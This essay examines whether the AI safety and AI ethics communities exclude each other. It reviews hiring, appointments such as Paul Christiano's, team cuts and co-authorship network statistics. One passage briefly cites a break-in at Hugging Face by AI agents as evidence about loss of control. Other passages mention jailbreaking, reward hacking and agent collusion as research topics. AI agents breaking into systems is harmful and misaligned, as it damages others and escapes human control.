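The most detailed study of recruitment into AI safety is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, which Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Archana Ahlawat, Amy Winecoff and Mona Wang published in *First Monday* in April 2024. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. According to the abstract, they looked at four ways the community forms: through web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

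They argue that recruiting and research reinforce each other. They begin with an imaginary student who joins a campus group out of concern about the ethics of technology, reads the forums and decides to work on AI risk. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading forum posts on how to make them safe. Eventually the student notices that the community that shaped these decisions also influences companies, journalists and governments. Nobody in the story deceives or pressures the student, but at each stage the student's advice, colleagues and reading come from the same people.

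Ahmed explained the study's origins in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, a podcast with Hendrix (2024). She and her colleagues started in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's money was arriving, and wondered whether the subject would still matter if the community dissolved within a year, but the community grew. Some computer science professors had used Future Fund grants to buy themselves out of teaching for a semester and saw the money as just another grant. Other people told Ahmed that they disagreed with some of effective altruism's ideas but liked the community. She had also seen forum posts suggesting that people play down a project's connection to effective altruism. Even if they do this to avoid prejudice, it gives others a reason to suspect people who aren't hiding any connection.

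Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out AI ethics, so their study does not show whether safety researchers are more insular than ethicists. They also studied how the safety community maintains itself, not how many outsiders apply to it or what happens to their applications.

Its route to publication is also a reason for some caution. Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who edited the special issue, told Hendrix that they had gathered papers about power in AI that other venues had rejected or that had not found a venue. Earlier reviewers had complained that some were too negative about the research community or generalised too much about people. The editors set up what Metcalf called a "supportive" process, in which contributors reviewed one another's work. Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL article appeared in the same issue. Burrell and Metcalf may well be right that computing venues are too sensitive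 to criticism, but review by like-minded critics is a weak check on a paper about another community's insularity.

People sometimes change communities. Torres told Hendrix that he had spent ten years in the movements he now criticises and much of his work then was on AI safety.

The safety community has also become much harder to describe as a small circle. By late 2025, applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate was nearly as low as Harvard's, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Students in ordinary computer science departments were also asking to work on safety. A programme with that many applicants can take people from unfamiliar backgrounds, but it can also fill every place with people who already talk like insiders.

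### Separation from academia

Safety researchers often have practical reasons for working outside universities. Academic departments can't afford to train the largest models, and even a fast conference takes about three months to publish a paper. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Researchers who expect AGI within two years will be especially reluctant to spend a year on peer review.

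Academics had also kept their distance from AI safety. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compared their old attitude with the suspicion people feel towards someone "who's trying to recruit you to their religion". David Krueger, an AI professor, has complained about safety researchers outside academia. When he asked them why they didn't publish in the usual venues, they tended to say that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

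This separation is from academia as a whole, including machine learning professors who have read no AI ethics. Ethicists are affected more than most because they work mostly in universities. A safety organisation that no longer recruits at academic conferences will seldom meet them, whatever it thinks of their politics.

Transformer's criticism carries extra weight because the publication's main funder is Coefficient Giving. It is not the work of a hostile outsider.

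### Referrals, reputation and vocabulary

Alex Altair, an independent safety researcher who had recently vetted applicants for a new team, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take someone he already knew. Most employers in any field would say the same, since a stranger has to be checked. This preference can have a large effect on who is hired, even when nobody dislikes anybody.

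Suppose 100 people apply for five jobs, and the staff know 20 of them. One in five applicants would do the job well in both groups, so there are four good candidates among the acquaintances and 16 among the strangers. A busy manager looks through the acquaintances first, hires the four good ones and then looks for a fifth among the strangers. Strangers make up 80% of the good candidates but get 20% of the jobs. If nearly all the ethicists who applied were strangers, the result would look just like discrimination against ethicists.

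The AI Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers publish and discuss their work, is a more selective offshoot of LessWrong. To become a member, a researcher must gain "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good material on LessWrong. The moderators state that working on alignment professionally is not enough. This rule keeps the discussion at a high level and is easy for regular LessWrong readers to meet, but a professor with 20 relevant papers would have to build a reputation from scratch on a website that also hosts posts about transhumanism and what Transformer describes as "techno-eugenics". That would probably deter anyone persuaded by the TESCREAL argument.

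Reputation matters more where there are few other checks on quality. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, coded ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external team's attempt to break its central claim, though nine seriously discussed their own limitations. The sample is small and only one person coded it, and Navaie puts the upper bound for independent checking at about 28% of such papers. If the finding is roughly right, an employer who wants to know whether an applicant's results hold up will often have to ask someone who knows the applicant.

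Vocabulary can also mislead employers. Two applicants may have found the same fault, but if one writes about "disparate impact" and the other about a "misspecified reward", a safety team will recognise only the second applicant's experience as relevant. A technical researcher interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* suggested that safety researchers might take more interest in studies of how people use computers if the wording and stated motives changed. If so, some of the work that safety teams now pass over is already useful to them.

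Mathematicians have found a way to partly avoid this. *Math for AI safety* invites readers to choose from a public list of open problems, and a companion site collects computer-checked proofs and verdicts on submitted solutions. The computer's check doesn't depend on who the author knows. But a study of how an algorithm affects welfare claimants can't be checked this way, and neither can most other work in AI ethics.

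### Efforts to broaden AI safety

Some safety researchers have criticised their community's insularity for years. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts, using a standard list of questions. When asked about the community's mistakes, the experts most often complained of overly theoretical arguments and of "being too insular". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cited this finding in spring 2026.

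The same article describes attempts to reach a wider public. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India, objects that people like him have had little say in AI safety. He helped found the Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme for people who make online videos. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares had long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, but in February they met Senator Bernie Sanders. Others doubt that a mass movement is wise. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that campaigners who take up data centres and child safety will end up dropping existential risk and waste the credibility that experts have built.

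The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to run its public engagement, but parted with him just over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the wording. Any organisation that depends on officials' goodwill would have trouble keeping an employee who had said that, so his case is poor evidence that the AI safety community rejects outsiders.

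These efforts bring in video makers and political organisers, who can help to win votes, but they don't necessarily bring in ethicists. The annual meeting of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI began with a broader purpose and invites researchers from both communities. *Studying People to Study AI* recruited most of its participants there. They liked the idea of the meeting, but one said that it still leaned towards safety because "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year".

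### The appointment of Paul Christiano

The best-known dispute over hiring someone from AI safety took place inside the US government. On 7 March 2024, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of Paul Christiano to the new US AI Safety Institute. They feared his association with effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. One source said officials had rushed him through the hiring process and nobody had known until that day. The order reportedly came from Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo.

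The story rested on two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation". VentureBeat didn't say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. It quoted no letter and named nobody who had resigned. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director had not yet answered its questions. VentureBeat had published earlier stories about a "widening web" of effective altruists in AI policy, so it may have been a natural place to take such a complaint. None of this makes the report false, and employees who leak against their own department usually want to stay anonymous.

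Even if the report was accurate in every detail, it combined two complaints, one about how Christiano was appointed and one about his beliefs. Staff will be angry if a minister imposes a colleague on them without a normal process, whoever it is. Nothing in the report connects the staff with AI ethics. NIST's scientists specialise in measurement, and some may simply have doubted that anyone could measure the dangers he worried about.

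Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists was the only person VentureBeat quoted by name on the appointment. President Biden's executive order had told the institute to work on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, among other things, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for that work. Christiano is a computer scientist, so this is more plausible for testing AI models than for the weapons themselves. Kaushik also sympathised with the staff, who faced the unfamiliar task of evaluating hypothetical risks, and said Raimondo should reconsider if she stood to lose her best scientists.

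Raimondo went ahead on 16 April. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names Christiano as head of AI safety, to test the most advanced models for abilities that could threaten national security. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team and pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers. He had also founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and started the project that became METR, which tests models for developers and the public.

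Raimondo appointed four other people the same day, and their backgrounds make it hard to argue that effective altruists had taken over the institute. Rob Reich, a political scientist and former director of Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society, became senior adviser, with the job of bringing in the views of civil society. Mark Latonero, who had worked on human rights for the United Nations and on NIST's own framework for managing AI risks, took charge of international relations. The anthropologist Adam Russell became chief vision officer, and Mara Quintero Campbell, a government lawyer and manager, ran operations. An ethicist could still object to the division of labour, since Christiano would test the models while Reich and Latonero talked to people outside the institute.

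Christiano stayed on through the controversy and the change of president. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* still described him as head of AI safety at CAISI, the institute's successor, and credited the agency with some of the best technical staff in Washington. By October he was its senior technical adviser, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*.

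Christiano has since acquired a more concrete conflict of interest than his ties to a philosophical movement. In September 2026, while advising a government centre that tests OpenAI's models, he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit and its safety committee (Raj, *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*). He said that joining was not an endorsement and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they can verify. That is a good standard, but the centre he advises is partly responsible for applying it.

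The centre's clearest case of exclusion by affiliation is that of Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher whom the White House removed as director after only days in the job in April 2026. Transformer says people attributed the decision partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. Ethicists had nothing to do with it. Christiano, by contrast, got his job despite opposition that reportedly came from NIST's own staff.

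### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Many ethicists trace their distrust of AI companies to December 2020, when Timnit Gebru left Google. She had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which criticised the environmental impact and biases of large language models, a technology central to Google's business. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees.

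In Gebru's account, she asked who had raised the objections and on what grounds. She told her managers that if they wouldn't meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave after her holiday. She also wrote to an internal group for women and their allies, criticising the company's treatment of minority staff. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, and said parts of that email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she never resigned and that Google fired her.

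Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, gave the company's account in an email to staff. He said that the authors had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. He described Gebru's message as an ultimatum and her departure as a resignation.

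The two accounts agree on most events but differ on whether an employee who threatens to leave has resigned, and on whether Google's objections were about scholarship or its products. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest in support of Gebru. In February 2021 the company dismissed Gebru's co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, and accused her of moving confidential files out of its systems. Mitchell had been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

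Neither account involves AI safety researchers. Gebru's dispute was with her employer, over a paper and the company's treatment of minority staff. Safety researchers at other companies have since had similar disputes. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, legal and communications staff checked papers for anything unflattering. A former researcher there said that claims about how good AI would be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides.

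### Cuts to ethics and safety teams

Companies have also closed whole teams. Twitter dismissed most of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. Microsoft closed its ethics and society team in early 2023 but kept a separate office that sets its responsible AI rules. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to work on generative products.

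Safety teams have not been secure either. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, days after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, who said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", joined Anthropic. Fortune (2025) reported fears in February that planned layoffs at NIST would gut the AI Safety Institute, less than a year after Raimondo had assembled its leadership.

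Companies seem to have cut whichever group was slowing down a product or costing money. They cut safety teams as well as ethics teams, which suggests they were not replacing ethicists with safety researchers. Still, the two communities have not fared equally. Leike could move to a rival that wanted his skills, while an ethicist who lost a job at Twitter had fewer places to go. That difference in demand could create resentment between the communities, even though neither caused the cuts. Lists of closed teams are a poor measure of the difference because companies often reassign the staff.

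### What a study of hiring would need

No published audit has tested whether employers in either community reject equally qualified applicants from the other. Economists have tested for racial discrimination by sending employers invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. Researchers could in theory use the same method here, with CVs that differ only in whether the applicant once ran an effective altruism group or volunteered for an algorithmic justice campaign.

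The field is probably too small to test for hiring bias by sending employers fictitious applications. If employers interviewed 30% of applicants from their own community and 20% of equally good applicants from the other, researchers would need about 290 applications of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI safety had little more than a thousand full-time workers in 2025, and far fewer of them hire. Many of those who do would also notice that nobody had heard of the applicant.

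Researchers could instead ask people who hire to rate profiles that they know are invented. Each profile would combine one of two research topics (loss of control or discrimination), one of two kinds of training (machine learning or sociology) and one of the two affiliations. If 75 people each rated all eight profiles, they would produce 600 ratings. Because the three features vary independently, researchers could separate the effect of affiliation from the effects of research topic and training. Raters might still treat affiliation as a clue to commitment or skill, so every profile should include the same work sample and statement of interest. Raters who know they are being studied may also hide their dislikes, which would make the study underestimate the effect of affiliation.

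Researchers could study real decisions if a fellowship such as MATS gave them its full list of applicants, including those it rejected, with test scores and backgrounds. They could then check whether people with the same scores but different backgrounds had the same chance of a place. This would still miss anyone who decided not to apply, so the researchers would also need to ask graduate students which employers and programmes they had ruled out, and why.

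*Studying People to Study AI* is a useful model for the questions to ask. It let participants define themselves as working on AI safety or ethics, and used four categories of research instead of forcing a choice between two camps. Its sample is not a good model, because it recruited mainly from a conference database and chose people with at least one publication or a senior job. People whom either community had kept out altogether were unlikely to be included.

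## Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship is the easiest form of inclusion to count, because the names on scientific papers are public, while employers rarely say whom they turned down. Roytburg and Miller published the first large count in December 2025, and it is the source of the 83% figure for ties within the same category. Leclerc cites it as evidence that the two communities "don't really talk to each other". The evidence is weaker than it looks, because of how Roytburg and Miller sorted people into groups and because some of their results would look much the same if the groups were random.

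### From 102,329 papers to 4,564 people

Roytburg and Miller started with all 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They left out preprints because no reviewer has vetted them and many later reappear as conference papers.

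To find relevant papers, the researchers read surveys of each field and drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "jailbreaking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "disparate impact" and "facial recognition". They found 11,831 papers containing at least one keyword. They also tested the lists on 225 hand-labelled papers. The safety list caught 91% of the safety papers but also matched 41% of the papers unrelated to safety. The ethics list caught 80% of the ethics papers but also matched 56% of the papers unrelated to ethics.

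They therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify each paper as mainly about AI safety or AI ethics, based on its title and abstract. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 people. Two annotators checked 120 of the classifications, and each agreed with more than 90% of them.

Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords in it by the number of keywords from both lists. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and any other is mixed. They scored each author in the same way, across all of that author's papers. They then dropped everyone with only one paper and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 people who had written a paper together.

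These labels are based on vocabulary, which is a poor guide to the community an author belongs to. The safety list includes "out-of-distribution" and "testing", so an engineer who makes image classifiers work in bad weather can count as a safety author without having heard of effective altruism. It also includes "explainability", which AI ethicists have studied for years. Many people in the AI safety community publish mainly preprints and forum posts, which the collection leaves out. As a result, many of the "safety" authors are not the people ethicists have quarrelled with, and some of those people are missing from the collection.

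### A network of six people

To illustrate the two main measures, suppose Ann, Bob and Cal work on safety and have each written papers with the other two. Dee, Eve and Fay work on ethics and have done the same. Cal and Dee have also written a paper together, so the network has seven links.

Homophily is the share of links that join people of the same group. Here it is six out of seven, or 86%. The rate for safety researchers alone is 75%, because three of the four links that involve them join two safety researchers. The rate for ethics researchers is the same. The overall rate is higher because the link between Cal and Dee, the only one that joins the two groups, is one of four links for each group but one of seven in total.

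Some homophily would occur by chance. If three safety labels and three ethics labels were assigned at random, two linked people would share a label 40% of the time, so 40% is the baseline for the 86%.

Bridge concentration measures how much the connections between the groups depend on a few people. It uses the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety researcher and each ethics researcher, which gives nine chains here. For example, the chain from Ann to Eve runs through Cal and Dee. Cal and Dee, the two best-connected people in the network, are on all nine chains, so the top two authors have a bridge concentration of 100%.

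The two groups' apparent dependence on Cal and Dee to stay in touch mostly reflects the structure of the network. Cal and Dee connect its two halves, whatever the people in it study. If we keep the links and shuffle the labels, Cal and Dee still lie on an average of 87% of the chains between "safety" and "ethics" people. Only the remaining 13 percentage points are related to the division between the two groups.

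### The results compared with chance

Roytburg and Miller made the same comparison by shuffling the labels in their real network many times.

| Measure | Actual network | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Links within one group (homophily) | 83.1% | about 51% |
| Shortest cross-group paths through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Shortest cross-group paths through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
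| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

They report that homophily was far above chance but don't give the chance level, which can be calculated from the rates for each group (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics). Those rates imply about 2.8 links between safety authors and 2.1 between ethics authors for every link between the groups, so safety authors account for 55% of all link ends. If the ends joined up at random, about 51% of the links (0.55² + 0.45²) would stay within a group.

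The results for bridges between the fields are much less striking. The top 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics, but they would lie on 52.9% if the field labels were unrelated to who writes with whom. For the top 5%, the difference is less than two percentage points. Both differences are statistically significant, so the division between the fields may have some effect. But most of the concentration exists because a few prolific people connect authors throughout the network, within fields as well as between them.

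Other sciences have the same pattern. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, Newman mapped collaborations in physics, biomedicine and computer science in the late 1990s. For the average physicist, 64% of the shortest paths to other physicists ran through a single collaborator, and the top ten collaborators accounted for 98%. About 70% of the paths to Newman ran through two people.

In a second test, Roytburg and Miller kept each author's number of co-authors the same but assigned the co-authors at random. The top 1% then lay on only 38.3% of the cross-group paths, so the real network is more concentrated than one with random co-authors. That would be expected if researchers work in teams and a few people belong to several. It is not evidence that the teams are divided between safety and ethics.

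Paths between safety and ethics evidently still existed after Roytburg and Miller deleted the 100 best-connected authors from the network, since the remaining members of the top 5% lay on 81.8% of them. Leclerc is therefore mistaken in concluding that the two communities would be "completely disconnected" without the best-connected authors. That conclusion is based on the share of paths running through the top 1% of authors, which fell to zero after the deletions. But the top 1% of 4,564 authors is about 46 people, and no path could run through them once they had been deleted. The share also fell to zero in both random versions of the network.

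In the abstract of the July 2026 conference version, Roytburg and Miller attribute more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the corresponding figure in their results is for 5% of authors.

Removing 400 of the best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, so they account for a disproportionate share of collaboration between the two fields. If prolific researchers stopped writing with people in the other field, the gap would widen noticeably.

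The last row of the table is better evidence of a gap. Chains of up to five steps connect fewer safety–ethics pairs than they would if the labels were random. However, they connect only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, so an ethics author is slightly easier to reach from a safety author than from another ethics author. Part of the distance between the groups comes from ethics authors being scattered, and would remain even if everyone were on good terms. At seven steps, the difference between cross-group pairs and the within-group average is only one percentage point and no longer statistically significant.

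### Counting the mixed authors

Half of the people in the network are mixed authors, so the results depend heavily on how Roytburg and Miller treated them. They write that more than four in five collaborations join authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but under their own definitions the 83.1% figure cannot mean this.

No link can join a pure safety author to a pure ethics author. Every paper in the collection contains a safety or ethics keyword, so if a pair like this wrote one together, at least one of them would no longer be pure. Homophily among pure authors would therefore be 100% however friendly the two communities were.

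Yet 17% of the links crossed between the groups, so those links must involve mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller seem to have put each mixed author in whichever group the author's vocabulary matched more closely. The overall rate of 83.1% supports this, because it follows exactly from the two group rates if every author is counted as either safety or ethics. The rates they give after deleting authors fit the same formula.

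If so, the 83.1% means that co-authors usually lean the same way, which is a much weaker finding than if they kept to one field. For example, someone who has written three papers on jailbreaking and one on gender bias would lean towards safety, so a paper they wrote with a full-time safety researcher would count as an insular link.

Many people cross over between the fields. Of the authors with two or more papers in the collection, 51% count as mixed. If authors had picked their papers at random, the share would be about 59% among those with two papers and higher among those with more. Authors do specialise, but less than one would expect if the fields were isolated from each other.

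The high homophily is also partly a result of the method, because Roytburg and Miller derived both the labels and the links from the same papers. When two people write a safety paper together, the paper links them and also pushes both of their scores towards safety. If researchers chose each paper's topic by tossing a coin and didn't care whom they worked with, co-authors would still tend to have the same label. For example, if two of them share one paper and have each written two others, each has a three in four chance of getting the shared paper's label, because both of the other papers would have to be on the opposite topic to change it. The two will therefore have the same label 62.5% of the time.

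Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this, because it breaks the connection between the label and the shared paper. The chance level of 51% is therefore too low, though nobody knows by how much. A fairer test would label each author using only papers written without that co-author. Roytburg and Miller could also check their keywords against the language model they used to class each paper as safety or ethics.

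Mixed authors may also affect the figure for five-step connections. If the shuffle had exchanged labels only among pure authors, the chance level would be the average over all pairs of pure authors, about 18.6%. The published level is 21.5%, probably because Roytburg and Miller also shuffled labels among mixed authors, who seem to be better connected. Measured against 18.6%, the shortfall for safety–ethics pairs would be closer to two points than five.

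A second network in the same study, which links papers that have an author in common, gives a different impression. Homophily is 71.2% overall but only 46.5% for safety papers, so more than half of the links that involve a safety paper lead to an ethics paper. Roytburg and Miller explain that a single person who writes one paper with each group creates such a link. Some people therefore contribute to both literatures, even if they do so with different colleagues.

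### Rates in other fields

A figure of 83% is not unusual. Feng and Kirkley (2020), in *Mixing Patterns in Interdisciplinary Collaboration Networks*, studied 2,022 researchers who work on AI in education, a field that draws on both computing and the social sciences. Of the pairs who had written together, 81% shared a main discipline, but so did 75% of the pairs who had never written together, because most of the researchers were computer scientists. Any preference for colleagues from the same discipline added only about six points.

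The equivalent difference for safety and ethics is about 32 points. Some of that comes from how Roytburg and Miller labelled people. Feng and Kirkley largely avoided this problem by classifying researchers by everything they had published, so one shared paper counted for little. Still, the difference is large enough that safety and ethics authors are probably further apart than the disciplines in AI in education.

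Feng and Kirkley also found that individual researchers had more varied backgrounds than one would guess from their teams. Researchers had often published in several fields but chose collaborators with a similar mixture. Feng and Kirkley suggest that this saves effort, since co-authors who already share methods and terms have less to explain to each other. The mixed authors in the AI network may be doing the same.

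Leclerc also compares the 17% for safety and ethics with an analysis by Lopes and colleagues, in which 35.2% of collaborations in Brazilian science crossed disciplines. That is about twice as high, but as Leclerc warns, the two figures don't measure the same thing. The number of categories also affects how often collaborators would come from the same group by chance. People who choose partners at random will stay within their own group half of the time if there are two equal groups, and a tenth of the time if there are ten. The 65% of Brazilian collaborations that stayed within a discipline may therefore be further above chance than the 83% in AI.

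Researchers can also become more insular without a dispute. In *Interdisciplinary patterns of a university*, Obermeier and Brauckmann (2010) examined publications from University College Dublin between 1998 and 2007. Collaboration within the university nearly doubled, almost entirely because researchers wrote more papers with others in their own school. The growth of AI safety can have a similar effect, because as the field hires more people, each of them has more potential co-authors nearby and less need to look elsewhere.

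Work across fields does not always depend on a few stars, either. *Feature analysis of multidisciplinary scientific collaboration patterns based on PNAS* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2017) examined 52,803 papers from one multidisciplinary journal and found that a considerable fraction of authors did interdisciplinary research, not just those with the most papers or collaborators. The large share of mixed authors in the AI network suggests something similar, however one interprets the top 1%.

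### What the papers are about

Two groups might write separately because they study different things. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined this in a March 2026 study, since revised, that compared the subjects of 3,555 papers. They sorted papers by source instead of vocabulary, so they included the preprints that Roytburg and Miller left out but missed ethics papers from general machine learning conferences.

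They drew up a list of 60 risks for ethics and 56 for safety. One of the two read every title and abstract, in random order, and assigned each paper up to three risks. The most common risk on the ethics list was bias in automated decisions, with 843 entries, followed by the lack of good ways to measure fairness, with 319. Only the ethics papers dealt with people's lack of recourse against automated decisions or with methods for involving affected people in the design, while collusion between AI agents and most of the techniques for tracing computations inside a neural network appeared only in the safety papers.

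The two fields also share many concerns. Researchers in both complain that benchmarks don't measure what their makers claim, and both try to work out how a machine could learn human values. Both study models whose weights anyone can download, though ethicists ask who is liable for them and safety researchers ask who might misuse them. Jailbreaking, or tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions, was once a safety subject but now appears at ethics conferences too.

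Despite these shared concerns, 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never refer to the other field. Ethics papers are more likely to attack the other field, but open attacks are rare in both literatures. Radical confrontation, one of the four modes of engagement, accounts for only 32 papers, 26 of them from ethics. It is hard to tell why a paper doesn't mention the other field, since its author may despise that field or may simply not need it.

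The two literatures seem to be converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They compared these lists year by year and found that the two collections have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have moved closer to the average ethics paper, while ethics papers have moved much less.

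This could mean that safety researchers are taking up ethicists' subjects, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh point out that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound the same. Researchers in both fields may also have been studying the same chatbots since 2022 and so use the same words to describe them. In the revised version, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh moved the result to a supplement and described this kind of analysis as too coarse to support detailed conclusions. The result is weak evidence at best that the two fields' subjects are becoming more similar, and similar subjects would not mean that people in the two fields had begun to work together.

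The subject classification also has a weakness, because only one person did it and nobody checked it against an independent reading. A second reader might have put a paper on opaque credit scoring under discrimination instead of lack of transparency, which would change how much the fields appear to overlap.

To assign the four modes, a language model, GPT-6 Luna, judged the papers, and the two researchers checked 272 of them. At first they agreed with it only moderately, scoring 0.48 for how directly a paper engaged with the other field and 0.38 for how far it combined the two, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The scores rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their judgements where they found those reasons convincing, so the final scores partly measure how persuasive the model's reasons were. Most papers probably do ignore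 the other field, but the count of 32 hostile papers could easily be off by several.

### Why separation is not yet exclusion

Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers between the two fields are more social and institutional than intellectual, because the fields share so many themes. This doesn't follow, because people who work on the same theme can still lack the shared skills they need to collaborate.

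One result from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favours this explanation. They found 59 papers in which researchers seriously tried to connect the two fields' concerns. About 31% of these dealt with moral reasoning and the elicitation of human values, compared with 10% of papers that addressed only one field's concerns. None dealt with making models robust to attack, compared with 20% of the single-field papers. Researchers seem to cross over where they don't need to master the other side's technical methods. If hostility were the main barrier, one would expect the opposite, since the two communities disagree far more bitterly about values than about robustness. But 59 papers is a small number, and a person can write about both fields without working with anyone from the other one.

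Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh ask whether some of the tension comes from different disciplinary backgrounds rather than moral disagreement. They leave the question to sociologists and anthropologists, and observe that nobody has studied the AI ethics community the way Ahmed and colleagues studied AI safety.

A co-authorship network can't show whether safety and ethics researchers refuse to work with each other, because it records only the collaborations that happened. Two universities could each have ten joint papers by the two groups. At the first, researchers might have sent ten invitations to people in the other group, all of which were accepted. At the second, they might have sent 100, of which 90 were refused. The networks would look identical, but only the second university might have a problem with exclusion. To tell them apart, researchers would need a record of the invitations, including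 those that were refused.

Workshop organisers and editors of joint volumes already have records of who accepted and declined their invitations. They could compare how often people accept invitations from their own community and from the other, and ask those who decline for a reason. Some people will say they are busy when they have another reason, but this matters less if researchers compare invitations to similar events, since people are presumably just as busy in both cases. The records would still omit ethicists whom nobody thought of inviting or whom someone considered but decided not to invite.

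Peer reviews would be better evidence of hostility, because several people judge the same work. If ethics reviewers consistently scored papers on deceptive AI lower than safety reviewers did, and safety reviewers did the same to papers on discrimination, the quality of the papers couldn't explain the gap. Different standards still could, so someone would also have to read the reviews to see whether reviewers objected to the methods, for example by asking for a larger sample, or dismissed the topic, for example by calling it a billionaire's fantasy. Conferences usually keep reviewers' names secret, so the organisers would have to match reviews to reviewers' fields themselves or give the data to researchers under an agreement.

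Collaborations that ended may be the most practical place to start, since part of the data already exists. Roytburg and Miller collected conference papers from 2020 to 2025, a period that includes the open letters of 2023. Researchers could take every pair who wrote together before the letters, use each person's earlier papers without the other to label them as safety or ethics, and see which pairs published together again. Suppose 40% of pairs within a field did, but only 25% of pairs across the fields. The letters might not explain the difference, because collaborations between fields may always be shorter. The researchers would therefore need the same two rates for an earlier period. If the gap grew from five points before 2023 to 15 afterwards, collaborations between the fields had become less likely to continue, relative to those within a field.

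They would then have to ask the people involved why they stopped working together. Co-authors stop when a student graduates, a grant runs out or someone moves to a company that restricts publication. But a few might say that they fell out over the letters, or that a colleague advised them to end the collaboration.

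## Proposed standards for arguing with the other side

Researchers who fell out over the letters of 2023 had no agreed rules for conducting the argument. Several scholars have proposed some, both before the letters and since, but the proposals are only advice, and nobody has the job of enforcing them. Some scholars want the two communities to cooperate on policy and leave their deeper differences alone, while others want more open argument about those differences. They also differ in how much they discuss pathologising, which means explaining an opponent's view as a symptom of ideology, delusion or bad faith instead of answering it.

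### Reasons to read the other side's work

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) appealed to each side's self-interest. They argued that near- and long-term concerns are wrongly seen as disconnected. In their view, researchers who worry about the long term should look at present problems because the policies, research directions and partnerships chosen now could affect later outcomes. Those who work on present problems could use the other group's forecasts and contingency planning.

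A law that lets inspectors examine hiring software might set the rules for inspecting far more capable systems later. Safety and ethics concerns have also become harder to separate since 2019. The break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents, for example, did damage at the time and is also evidence about loss of control.

People who follow this advice have to check whether their own goals depend on the other community's work before calling it irrelevant. They don't have to like or trust its members, which makes the advice easy to accept. But the advice doesn't prevent accusations about motives, since a person can read everything their opponents publish and still consider them corrupt.

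### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement from constitutional law. People reach one when they support the same policy for different reasons and don't try to settle whose reasons are right. Stix and Maas say that such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. They recommend the method when both sides want to deal with an urgent practical problem but their underlying disagreement looks intractable, either because nobody expects to resolve it soon or because the people involved lack the time to work through it.

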